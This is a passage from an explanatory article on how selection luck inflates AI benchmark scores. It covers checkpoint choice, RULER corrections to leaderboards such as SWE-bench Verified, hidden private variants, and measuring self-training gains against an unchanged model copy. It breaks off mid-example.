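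The developer can instead make the intervals for all eight models wide enough that, 95% of the time, every interval contains its model's true score. The intervals are then safe to use whichever model wins. The winner's interval runs from 68.5% to 79.7%, which is narrower than the typical conditional interval but wider than necessary when one model is far ahead. Andrews and colleagues' hybrid method combines the two approaches so that the interval cannot become extremely wide. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* notes that the hybrid interval never becomes quite as narrow as the ordinary one, even when the winner is obvious.

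Conditional intervals and shrinkage use the other models' scores differently. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* contrasts two approaches in genetic studies: empirical Bayes methods, which use the whole set of results, and a conditional method, which corrects each result without using the others. In the eight-model case, the conditional calculation uses the runner-up's score only as the threshold the winner had to beat. It needs no assumption about typical true scores, which makes it safer for an unusual winner, but it leaves out information that could narrow the interval.

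The calculation also requires an exact description of how the developer chose the model. If the developer tried 20 models and listed only eight, or passed over the top scorer because it was too slow, the formula above does not apply.

### Choosing a method

Readers who have just the published averages can only approximate the error variance. Under Wang's approximation for the paired standard error, this variance is about half of p × (1 − p) / n, or 2.1 squared percentage points for 500 questions at 70% accuracy.

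| Data available | For the winner's true score | For the average result of the procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published averages only | Shrinkage with an approximate error variance, plus a hybrid interval if the choice rule is known | The breeder's equation, if the candidates are typical |
| Results for each question | Shrinkage with reliability estimated from the paired differences | Cross-validation or repeated splits, with SIREN for margins of error if the shortlist is fixed |
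| Fresh questions | A new test of the winner and the baseline | New runs of the whole procedure, each scored on fresh questions |

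## Measuring selection among finished checkpoints and leaderboard entries

Finished training runs are the simplest place to measure selection on its own, because choosing a checkpoint doesn't change it.

### Three rules for choosing a checkpoint

Chang and colleagues compared three rules for choosing a checkpoint from a run of supervised fine-tuning. All three use a selection set, which the researchers call validation data:

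- Generated accuracy: each checkpoint answers the validation questions, and the developer keeps the one with the most correct answers.
- Checkpoint agreement: the developer finds the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints, and keeps the checkpoint that gives it most often. This rule needs no answer key.
- Validation loss: the developer measures how unlikely each checkpoint finds the words of the reference answers, and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest value. This is a common choice in practice.

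The researchers measured three gains for each selection rule, using test questions that the rule had not used to choose. The budget gain is the rise in test accuracy when a rule can use the full validation set instead of only 32 questions. The gain over validation loss compares the rule with one that chooses by validation loss on the same questions. The gain over the last checkpoint is the selection effect, because it compares the chosen checkpoint with the one the developer would have kept without testing.

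The main analysis covers 60 mathematical runs in 19 configurations, each a different combination of model, task and training set-up. The full validation sets held 305 to 313 questions. For each run, the researchers shuffled the validation questions 200 times, applied the rules to the first 32, 64, 128 and 256 questions and then to all of them, and averaged the results. The table shows the chosen checkpoint's test accuracy minus that of the last checkpoint, in percentage points:

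| Validation questions | Generated accuracy | Checkpoint agreement | Validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | −0.31 | −0.14 | −0.75 |
| 64 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.74 |
| 128 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| 256 | −0.07 | +0.09 | −0.69 |
| 305 to 313 | +0.01 | +0.15 | −0.70 |

More validation data clearly helped selection by generated accuracy, improving its result by 0.32 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.56). With the full validation set, it also beat selection by validation loss by 0.71 points (0.25 to 1.22), but it beat the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points (−0.33 to 0.35).

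With 32 questions, choosing by generated accuracy did slightly worse on average than keeping the last checkpoint, and the extra questions only made up that loss. Nearly all of the 0.71-point lead over validation loss exists because validation loss picked checkpoints 0.70 points worse than the last one. A study that reported only the gain from using more questions or the lead over validation loss could recommend a rule that gained almost nothing over keeping the last checkpoint.

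The interval makes an average gain of more than about a third of a point unlikely for runs like these, though it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The average gain from generated accuracy was positive in 9 of the 19 configurations and negative in 10, with no obvious group in which selection helped.

A developer who chose and scored a checkpoint on the same questions would overestimate the gain by an amount that also depends on the selection rule. In the split-half test described earlier, the lead of the most accurate checkpoint shrank by 1.29 points on the other half of the questions. When Chang and colleagues chose by checkpoint agreement instead, the lead shrank by 0.31 points. Checkpoint agreement does not use the correct answers, so a lucky run of correct answers can affect its choice only indirectly.

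### Repeating the study

The main analysis reused existing runs, and the researchers designed it after seeing the results of those runs. For a stricter test, they trained 12 new models on common-sense questions and fixed the analysis before training began. They used 32 or 1,024 validation questions to choose checkpoints, then tested the chosen checkpoints on 4,000 other questions.

The pattern was the same. Selecting checkpoints by generated accuracy had a budget gain of 0.87 points and beat selecting by validation loss by 1.05 points, but its gain over the last checkpoint was 0.09 points (−0.06 to 0.22). With 32 questions, the selected checkpoints were 0.78 points worse than the last one.

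Another check used 12 existing runs on school mathematics and a new validation set of 1,024 questions. The gain over the last checkpoint was larger, at 0.35 points, but the interval ran from −0.36 to 1.34. Both smaller studies covered only four configurations, so their intervals are rough.

The original validation sets also contained reworded versions of the same questions. The 305 school mathematics questions, for example, came from 244 distinct questions. Keeping one version of each question reduced the budget gain to 0.22 points and left the gain over the last checkpoint near zero, at −0.09.

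The last checkpoint may have been hard to beat because the researchers steadily reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, towards the end of each run. This usually lets a model settle, so late checkpoints tend to be good. The study also covers only models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### Peaks on a small test

In reinforcement learning, the last checkpoint can be a bad default. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward kept rising for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A developer has to test the checkpoints of such a run to find a good one, and a small test can be very misleading.

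Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions from each dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions, slightly above published results of 65.6% and 41.2% for 7-billion-parameter models. On 500 questions from each dataset, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%, well below both published results. Some neighbouring checkpoints also swapped ranks.

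On a 36-question test, each answer is worth 2.8 points, so the drops of 11.1 and 6.7 points amount to about four answers on one dataset and between two and three on the other. The standard error of such a score is about 8 points, so choosing the best of several similar checkpoints could easily produce gaps of this size.

But luck in the selection may not explain the whole drop. The 36 questions may have been easy for every checkpoint, and the conditions of the two tests may have differed. Verma reports a second evaluation of the same model, also with 500 questions per dataset, in which it averaged 23.1% instead of 30.8%. Random error alone can't explain a gap that large. Possible causes include different questions, a different description of the search tool and a different way of extracting the model's answers, but Verma had not determined which was responsible. In both evaluations, the same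 training recipe produced the best model of its family.

Verma now uses at least 500 questions to choose checkpoints, because the 95% margin on a single score near 50% is then 4.4 points instead of 16.3. The margin for the difference between two scores from separate 500-question tests is larger, at 6.2 points, so a true gap of 5 points could still go undetected. If two checkpoints answer the same 500 questions and differ on 15% of them, a paired comparison reduces that margin to 3.4 points.

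### How RULER corrects a leaderboard

Someone reading a leaderboard usually can't test the entries again, but may be able to download a table of which entry solved which task. Xu and colleagues use such tables to calculate a Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report, or RULER. The method treats the published scores as if they were true scores, draws smaller tests from the published tasks, and measures how lucky the winners of those small tests are. For SWE-bench Verified, the steps are:

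1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats. Keep every entry's result on each drawn task, so that luck shared by all the entries still cancels.
2. Rank the entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on all 500.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by sqrt(268 / 500), or 0.73, because a test of 268 tasks contains more luck than one of 500.
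6. Subtract the result from the published top score.

Repeating the calculation for second place, third place and so on gives a correction for each position, regardless of which entry holds it.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, but that underestimates the effect of luck when entries are closely matched. Suppose two entries are equally good, but one is a point ahead by luck. The bootstrap treats that gap as real, so the lucky entry wins too many of the simulated tests. Drawing fewer tasks each time makes random error larger, so it more often outweighs such accidental gaps.

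Very small samples also hide real gaps between models. Xu and colleagues simulated pairs of models on 500 tasks. When the true scores were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score was 1.23 points too high on average, and the RULER correction reduced that error to 0.22 points. When the true scores were 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always won, so there was almost nothing to correct, but RULER still subtracted 0.18 points on average.

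The researchers set the size of each draw at the number of tasks raised to the power 0.9, and fixed this rule before looking at the results. Powers between 0.4 and 0.8 would have given larger corrections at the top of all 14 leaderboards they studied. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction for first place would have been 1.91 points with a power of 0.4, compared with 1.12 with 0.9.

### Checking the correction

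To test RULER on real data, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, ranked the entries on one half and scored them on the other. Correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73 across the 14 benchmarks, and from 1.96 to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified.

The correction was less accurate on some small benchmarks. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has only 50 tasks, the winner's corrected score was still 3.22 points too high. On Tau2 Airline, a customer-service test also with 50 tasks, the correction was about 1.6 points too large.

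In a second check, the researchers simulated 100 leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, so they knew every true score. They compared RULER with three other corrections:

| Correction | Average error left in the winner's score | Typical size of the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| RULER | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Sample splitting | +0.06 | 1.64 |

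Shrinkage did little because it estimates reliability from the whole leaderboard. The 173 entries differ widely in true score, so the estimated reliability is high and shrinkage barely changes the scores. But the winner competes mainly with a few entries close to it, and luck matters much more among those. Repeated sample splitting removed nearly all of the average error, but its corrections varied more from one leaderboard to another.

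No method makes a single winner's score precise. Correcting the average overstatement doesn't remove the random error on a particular test, so the typical error after RULER's correction was still about 1.5 points.

### The top of SWE-bench Verified

In the February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, two entries tied for first place at 79.2%. RULER estimates that the first-place score alone is overstated by 1.12 points. Because of the tie, Xu and colleagues average the corrections for first and second place and subtract the result, 0.90 points, from each leader's score, which gives 78.3%.

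The leaders' advantage over the entries just below them shrinks by less. Three entries tied for fifth place with 76.8%, and RULER subtracts 0.63 points from each, so the gap between first and fifth falls only from 2.4 points to 2.1. Correcting only the leader's score would make the gain from choosing it look too small.

RULER also uses the simulated tests to estimate how certain the ranking is. The top three entries came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the simulations. For each entry, the method finds the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of its simulated ranks. Starting from the top, it groups entries into a tier as long as their ranges all share at least one rank.

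The leading tier on SWE-bench Verified contains 13 of the 173 entries. The benchmark's 500 tasks are too few to rank these 13 confidently, though they may not be equally good. Using a 99% range would expand the tier to 29 entries. The tasks come from only 12 software projects, and allowing for correlation between results within a project shrinks the tier to four. The estimated overstatement barely changes, so it is more dependable than the tier's size.

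Three of the top seven entries, including both leaders, use versions or settings of the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus, in different harnesses. Much of the competition at the top is therefore between harnesses.

The other benchmarks give very different results:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected score | Entries in leading tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
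| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3 | 43.4 | 4 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |

Tau2 Telecom has far fewer tasks than SWE-bench Verified but a smaller correction, because its leader is well ahead of most of its competitors.

### More entries, higher scores

Adding entries to a leaderboard raises the expected top score even if the new entries are no better than the old ones. Each entry is another chance for a very lucky result, and the top score can only stay the same or rise. Suppose every entry has a true score of 70% on a test of 500 questions, and the part of the error specific to each entry has a standard deviation of 1.22 points, as in the earlier reliability example. The expected maximum then gives:

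| Entries | Average top score | Average number of times the record rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 70.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 71.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 73.1 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 74.0 | 6.5 |

The last column assumes that all the entries are equally good. The newest of n entries is then as likely as any other to have the highest score, so it sets a record with probability 1/n. The average number of rises after the first entry is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n.

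The SWE-bench Verified record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than RULER's correction of 0.9 points. If all 173 entries had been equally good, luck would have raised the record only about five times on average over the leaderboard's whole history. Together, the 13 rises are therefore good evidence of progress, although many of the individual rises are not.

The comparison with 0.9 points is rough because that estimate describes the leaderboard in February 2026, when it had more entries than during 2025. A paired comparison between each new record-holder and the previous one would test each rise better.

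### Entries that nobody sees

RULER can only account for entries in the published table. If a developer tests 27 variants privately and publishes only the best, the table contains one entry and the method doesn't account for the other 26 chances for a lucky score. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting among the problems their correction doesn't cover.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues' study of Chatbot Arena, gives an idea of how large this effect could be. They submitted two identical copies of a model, and the scores had margins of error of about 20 points. If those were 95% margins, the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average. Visitors vote on each variant separately, so the variants share less of their luck than they would on a fixed set of questions.

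The researchers mainly objected that only a few companies could test many variants privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. If every developer had the same number of private attempts, companies' scores would be overstated by more similar amounts, which would distort the ranking less. When the numbers are unequal, a company can rank above an equally good competitor just by making more attempts.

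Researchers who tuned language models had met the same problem earlier. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, argued that a method's best score means little without the number of settings its developers tried. They proposed reporting the expected best validation score for each possible number of trials. If F(v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, the chance that the best of n trials scores v or less is:

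chance = F(v)^n

Suppose four trials scored 60, 64, 68 and 72. A single random draw averages 66. The best of two draws averages 68.5 and the best of four 70.5, if the same trial can be drawn more than once. Plotting these averages for two methods shows which is better at each budget. Dodge and colleagues found published comparisons in which researchers would have reached a different conclusion with a larger or smaller budget. The calculation makes the comparison fairer, but the expected best score is still too high because validation scores contain luck.

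The number of attempts can also differ when an independent organisation collects the scores. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from 59 benchmarks into an index of model capability. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example with different amounts of thinking time or from different providers, Epoch takes the highest. Epoch does this to capture the upper end of what each model can do, and a setting with more thinking time may really be better. But if four settings were equally good on a 500-question test, and their errors had the same standard deviation of 1.22 points, taking the highest score would add about 1.3 points by luck on average.

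Taking a model's highest score across its settings pushes each benchmark result upwards, so averaging over many benchmarks wouldn't remove the bias. This would matter little if every model had the same number of settings, but a model with several thinking levels has an advantage over one tested only once. Epoch AI limits the problem by combining only results for models with the same name and release date, so a developer can't gain extra chances by releasing updated versions over several months.

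### Evidence that heavy reuse did little harm

Two studies from 2019 seem to contradict these concerns. Researchers had used the same image-recognition tests for years, repeatedly adjusting their models and keeping the changes that raised the score. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images for two of those tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

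Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images. But the models stayed in much the same order, and a lead on the old images usually became a larger lead on the new ones. If the leading models had been ahead mainly through luck, after years of selection on the same images, they should have lost much of their advantage. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

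Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Entrants could repeatedly check their scores on a public test during a competition, while a separate test decided the final ranking. The researchers compared scores on the two tests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, meaning success on the public test that didn't carry over to the final one.

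The 2019 results are compatible with the newer ones because we would expect little inflation from either kind of study when tests are large and candidates differ widely in true score. The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 images, 100 times the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the example with 100 equally good entries, 50,000 questions would reduce the luck in the top score from 3.1 points to 0.3. The image models also differed much more in true score than neighbouring checkpoints do, so luck had less influence on their ranking.

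Recht and colleagues asked whether years of adjusting models to one test had made progress look greater than it was, whereas RULER estimates the luck in the top scores of a single ranking. That luck would be present even if each developer had used the test only once. A leaderboard can therefore reflect progress over several years fairly and still overstate its current leader's score.

The 2019 results are less reassuring when developers train a model on a test's own style of question, as Singh and colleagues did with Chatbot Arena data. The resulting gain would also appear on fresh questions of the same style, so only a test with other kinds of questions would show how narrow it was.

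## Measuring improvement against an unchanged copy

If a developer trains the chosen system further, its true score may change, and measuring that change requires new tests. The "parent" is the system before this further training, and the "child" is the system after it.

### The procedure

1. Score the parent again on fresh questions. Its selection score is probably too high and would hide part of the gain from training.
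2. Score the child on the same questions, with the same harness, settings and limit on answer length. Easier questions or better tools then can't explain a gain.
3. Compare the parent and child question by question, which reduces the standard error.
4. Train several children from the same parent with different seeds, and average their gains. A single child may come from a lucky or unlucky training run.
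5. Whenever a child takes the test, give it to an unchanged copy of the parent too. Training can't explain any change in the copy's results, so the change must come from the evaluation.

A developer who releases the best of several children selects again. The training method's improvement effect is the average gain across all the children.

The unchanged copy is most useful when researchers count the individual questions that a model gained or lost. Suppose an unchanged model takes a 100-question test twice, with an even chance of getting each question right. Its accuracy will be about 50% both times, but about 25 questions will go from right to wrong and another 25 from wrong to right. Someone comparing the two sets of answers might conclude that the model had forgotten a quarter of the test and learned another quarter.

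### Three rounds of self-training

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, compared trained versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with an unchanged copy. Each trained version went through three rounds. In every round, a model answered 256 mathematics problems, a filter removed some of the answers, and Qwen3-8B trained on the rest. The main versions differed in where the answers came from and how the filter worked:

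- STaR: Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and the filter kept those that matched an answer key.
- Majority vote: Qwen3-8B answered each problem eight times, and the filter kept an answer that agreed with the most common result. This needs no answer key.
- Distillation: gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, wrote the answers, and the filter used the answer key.

The researchers used distillation as a positive control, a treatment they expected to work. Without such a control, finding no new abilities after self-training might only mean that the evaluation could not detect them.

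The researchers used three test sets because a model can lose only problems it already solves and learn only those it doesn't. The first two sets were 200 problems from MATH-500 and 60 from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, a difficult American school math competition. The third contained 1,163 problems that Qwen3-8B had solved between 25% and 75% of the time in an earlier test. At each evaluation, the model answered every problem 128 times with some randomness and once at temperature zero.

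### Different answers from the same model

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next word, which is called greedy decoding. In principle, this gives the same answer every time. But when Xu, Yan and colleagues evaluated the same untrained model twice on the 200 MATH-500 problems, it failed 9 problems in the second run that it had solved in the first, and solved 6 that it had failed.

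The main cause was that a server processes several requests together, and the mix can change the order in which it adds numbers. The server rounds these sums, so a different order can change the last decimal place. If two words are almost equally likely, that is enough to change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. On one geometry problem, two answers from the untrained model were identical for 1,523 characters, then diverged, with one ending in 180, the correct answer, and the other in 120.

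To test this explanation, the researchers ran the 200 problems twice, sending 64 requests at a time, and 16 verdicts changed between the runs. When they sent requests one at a time, only 4 changed. Those 4 may have changed because of other customers' requests on the same servers or because of the underlying hardware and software.

A single greedy answer is therefore a poor record of whether a model can solve a problem. The researchers instead used the share of the 128 random answers that were correct. After the first evaluation, they counted a problem as solved if that share was 59% or more and unsolved if it was below 41%. In between, the problem kept its previous status. These limits are two standard errors either side of 50%. By this measure, the untrained model lost one MATH-500 problem and learned none. On the set of 1,163 problems, the share that changed status fell from 18.9% to 0.8%.

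### Abilities that appear by chance

Researchers also want to know whether training helps a model solve problems it could not solve before. One measure counts a problem as newly acquired if the parent got it wrong in all 128 attempts and the child got it right at least once. By this measure, the untrained model acquired 7 of the 25 AIME problems (28%) that it had earlier failed in every attempt.

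In all seven cases, the second evaluation contained exactly one correct answer. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time, and will succeed at least once in the next 128 attempts 72% of the time. About a fifth of such problems would therefore look newly solved without any training.

The answer to one of the seven problems is a probability whose denominator is a power of two. The untrained model usually divided by 32,767 instead of 32,768, but avoided this mistake once in the second set of 128 attempts. The distilled model solved it 49 times, and the measure counts both results as a new ability.

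Requiring two correct answers removed all seven false gains in one comparison, but false gains remained across a larger set of comparisons. Every training run began with a test of the untrained parent model, so Xu, Yan and colleagues had 11 evaluations of it, which they could pair in 110 ways. On average, the untrained model still appeared to acquire 5.8% of unreached problems under the stricter rule. A model trained by majority vote on the AIME problems themselves appeared to acquire 4.8%. With only four evaluations of the untrained model, the estimated false-gain rate could have ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%.

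### Cut-off answers and disagreeing runs

Comparing a trained model with an unchanged copy can't reveal measurement errors caused by a change in the model's writing style. On the set of 1,163 problems, the distilled model seemed to lose 177 problems and learn 161, which made distillation look like the most harmful method. But the model had learned its teacher's wordy style, and the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. Among answers that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5% over the three rounds. This increase may overstate the benefit of distillation, because answers to easier problems are more likely to finish, but the apparent losses are not good evidence of damage either. Developers should record how many answers reach the limit at every checkpoint.

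Results also varied with the training seed. On 175 problems, the researchers divided the number of problems each model lost by the number it learned, so a lower ratio is better. With three different seeds, the ratios were 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33 for majority vote, and 0.70, 0.74 and 0.45 for STaR. Majority vote did better in the first pair of runs, and STaR did better in the other two. On the full set of problems, the 95% interval for the first majority-vote run was 0.46 to 0.79. The other two majority-vote runs fell outside it, because an interval from a single run accounts for the choice of problems but not for the seed.

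Small tests caused further false alarms. With 10 prompts, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests seemed to fall by 10 points after self-training, but the fall disappeared with 50 prompts.

### Testing each problem against a pooled baseline

Xu, Yan and colleagues combined the 11 evaluations of the untrained parent model instead of choosing a better threshold. This gave them 1,408 attempts at each AIME problem, and they used Fisher's exact test to compare these with the child's 128. The test calculates how often chance alone would give the child so many of the correct answers if parent and child were equally good.

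Suppose the parent never solves a problem and the child solves it twice. Both correct answers then fall among the child's 128 attempts, out of 1,536 in total. The probability of this happening by chance is:

(128 / 1,536) × (127 / 1,535) = 0.7%

With only one correct answer, the probability is 8.3%, which is weak evidence of improvement. Testing 60 problems also creates 60 chances for a false alarm, so the researchers applied a standard correction designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the detected improvements on average. As a check, they treated each of the 11 parent evaluations in turn as if it came from a child, and the test detected no improvement in any of them.

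The table shows how many AIME problems improved in each run, grouped by how often the untrained model had solved them in 1,408 attempts. Where there were three runs, the numbers are in seed order.

| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Never solved (10 problems) | Solved 1 to 5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 3, 4, 2 | 7, 7, 6 | 26, 26, 25 |
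| Majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| STaR | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning on majority vote | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| None | not applicable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Distillation raised accuracy by an average of 14.5 points across its three seeds (95% interval about 11 to 18). Majority vote raised it by 0.8 points (interval about −5 to 7). A developer who tried only the first seed would have reported a gain of 3.3 points.

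The untrained model solved 22 problems at most five times each. Distillation improved 8 to 11 of these in each run, and self-training improved 0 to 2. The researchers tested whether distillation simply had a larger effect on every kind of problem by fitting a statistical model that allowed for each method's overall gain. Compared with STaR, distillation raised the odds of solving a rarely solved problem by a further factor of almost 7. Majority vote had no clear extra effect on these problems.

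The evidence on the ten never-solved problems is inconclusive. Distillation improved results on five of them in at least one run, and self-training on two, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The paper also states that no self-trained model solved any of the ten more than once in 128 attempts. This conflicts with the two self-training improvements it reports, since each would require at least two correct answers.

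The model trained with reinforcement learning may have improved on more problems than the test detected. All three seeds of that method ended in endless repetition. In the run shown, 76% of the final answers hit the length limit, and cut-off answers count as wrong.

Self-training also caused real losses on some problems. Of the 1,163 problems in the set, the model trained with STaR lost 106 and learned 149, although its average accuracy rose by 5.6 points. The model trained with majority vote lost 88 and learned 145. An untrained model evaluated the same number of times typically seemed to lose 8 and learn 10. The model solved a problem about the binary form of 199 in 104 of 128 attempts before majority-vote training, but in only 8 afterwards. In one wrong answer, it converted the number correctly but counted six ones instead of five.

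The researchers chose problems near the boundary between solved and unsolved, so those counts don't measure a general rate of forgetting. All the training results also come from one model and only about 270 training steps. The training problems were much easier than AIME, so self-training gave the model little opportunity to learn to solve harder ones.

### Improvement without changing the model

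A system can also improve when its harness changes and the model stays the same. In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), AI agents played games, studied their mistakes and saved notes and programs for later games. The researchers scored the agents on separate games that the agents could not study. The parent here is the model without the saved files, and the child is the same model with them.

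Over 20 rounds of chess, Claude Fable 5's score in these held-out games rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, the average of its last five checkpoints. It wrote its own chess engine and repaired it after particular defeats. Over the same period, Claude Opus 5 rose from 25.0% to 66.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol from near 0% to 36.9%, while several other models barely improved and a few got worse. New files had to pass checks that they were valid and would run, but they didn't have to raise the score, so the gains reflect changes to the agents rather than the selection of high-scoring versions.

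Each starting score came from only 12 games, so its standard error could be as large as 14 points. An unchanged copy playing as many games as the developing agent would give a more precise baseline, but it wouldn't show what caused the gains, because the agents both received feedback from their games and used extra computation to write tools. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues say their experiment doesn't separate these causes and suggest comparing the agents with others that use the same amount of computation but receive no feedback.

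### New abilities or better use of old ones

Even a well-measured gain does not show what the model has learned. If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts before training and 90% afterwards, the gain is an improvement effect. But training may only have made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, which is selection among its possible answers.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening. They start from the observation that models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. In one version of their theory, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

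new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The reward is the model's own confidence in the answer, for example the logarithm of the answer's old probability. With that reward and a β of 0.5, two answers that start with probabilities of 60% and 40% end with 77% and 23%. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. Without outside feedback, such training adds no information, but it can make a single attempt as good as the best of many attempts.

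Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses outside information, such as an answer key or software tests. But as *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) explains, it can reward only answers that the model produces, so it can't reward a successful approach the model never tries. Huang and colleagues likewise found that deliberate exploration can overcome a limit of training a model only on its best-rated existing answers.

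Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. To look for new abilities, they measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts per problem solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after.

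Both results can be true at once. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 100% but lowers the other to zero. Average accuracy rises from 10% to 50%. With 64 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, so the researchers also read the reasoning. The original model solved 25 very hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and reached at least one solution through sound reasoning in 24 of them. Unlike the model trained with reinforcement learning, the distilled model outperformed the original at every number of attempts.

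Sharpening can still produce large gains. In one set of experiments, Yue and colleagues found that the original model could solve far more of the problems in 256 attempts than the trained models solved in one. The gap was more than 40 points for all six training methods they tried. A developer could therefore greatly improve first-attempt accuracy without teaching the model to solve any new problem.

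### The newest evidence

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the trained model solves a problem that the original could not solve with any number of attempts. No experiment can confirm this directly, because even random text would eventually contain the right answer. So researchers can compare only what the models solve within a fixed number of attempts.

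Several recent results support the sharpening account. Verma found that reinforcement learning raised the first-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points, but the original model solved more problems than the trained one when each had 64 attempts. That experiment cost about three dollars, so it is weak evidence on its own. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The researchers chose these problems from single greedy answers, so some of the apparent gains may be due to chance. The paper reports that longer training produced a modest gain in reasoning on top of a much larger gain from better formatting.

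Others argue that short training runs give models too little time to find new methods. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which claims that prolonged reinforcement learning can solve problems that the original model failed even after many attempts. The model's earlier training may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to models partway through pretraining raised both first-attempt accuracy and pass@32. When the models were first trained on written solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised only first-attempt accuracy. The paper suggests that the written solutions had already taught the models most of what they would otherwise have learned through reinforcement learning.

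Outside help can also extend what a model learns from reinforcement learning. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all get the same reward and the model has no success to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher's guidance on a few problems near the limit of the model's ability, so that some attempts succeeded. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning. But the teacher supplied some of the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the model would have discovered it alone.

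Researchers can also interpret the same result differently. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints. Its first-attempt accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They call this sharpening, partly because the model's internal ability to distinguish sound reasoning from mistakes hardly changed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* counts a rise in pass@k at large k as expansion.

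Comparing overall pass@k is fair to both models, because luck is equally likely to favour either one. But a list of problems that only the trained model solved will usually contain some lucky successes. To claim that training made those particular problems solvable, researchers need to know how many problems an untrained copy would solve on a second try after missing them on the first.

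## Separating the effects in loops that revise and select repeatedly

Self-improving systems mix selection and improvement in every round, because each round revises a system, tests the revisions and starts again from the winner.

### One round of the loop

In a keep-if-better loop, a language model rewrites the incumbent several times, and the best-scoring rewrite replaces the incumbent only if it scores higher. The loop usually reuses the same selection questions in every round.

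Here is one invented round with four rewrites:

| System | True score | Score on the selection set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbent | 60 | 63 |
| Rewrite A | 50 | 51 |
| Rewrite B | 56 | 58 |
| Rewrite C | 58 | 59 |
| Rewrite D | 62 | 66 |

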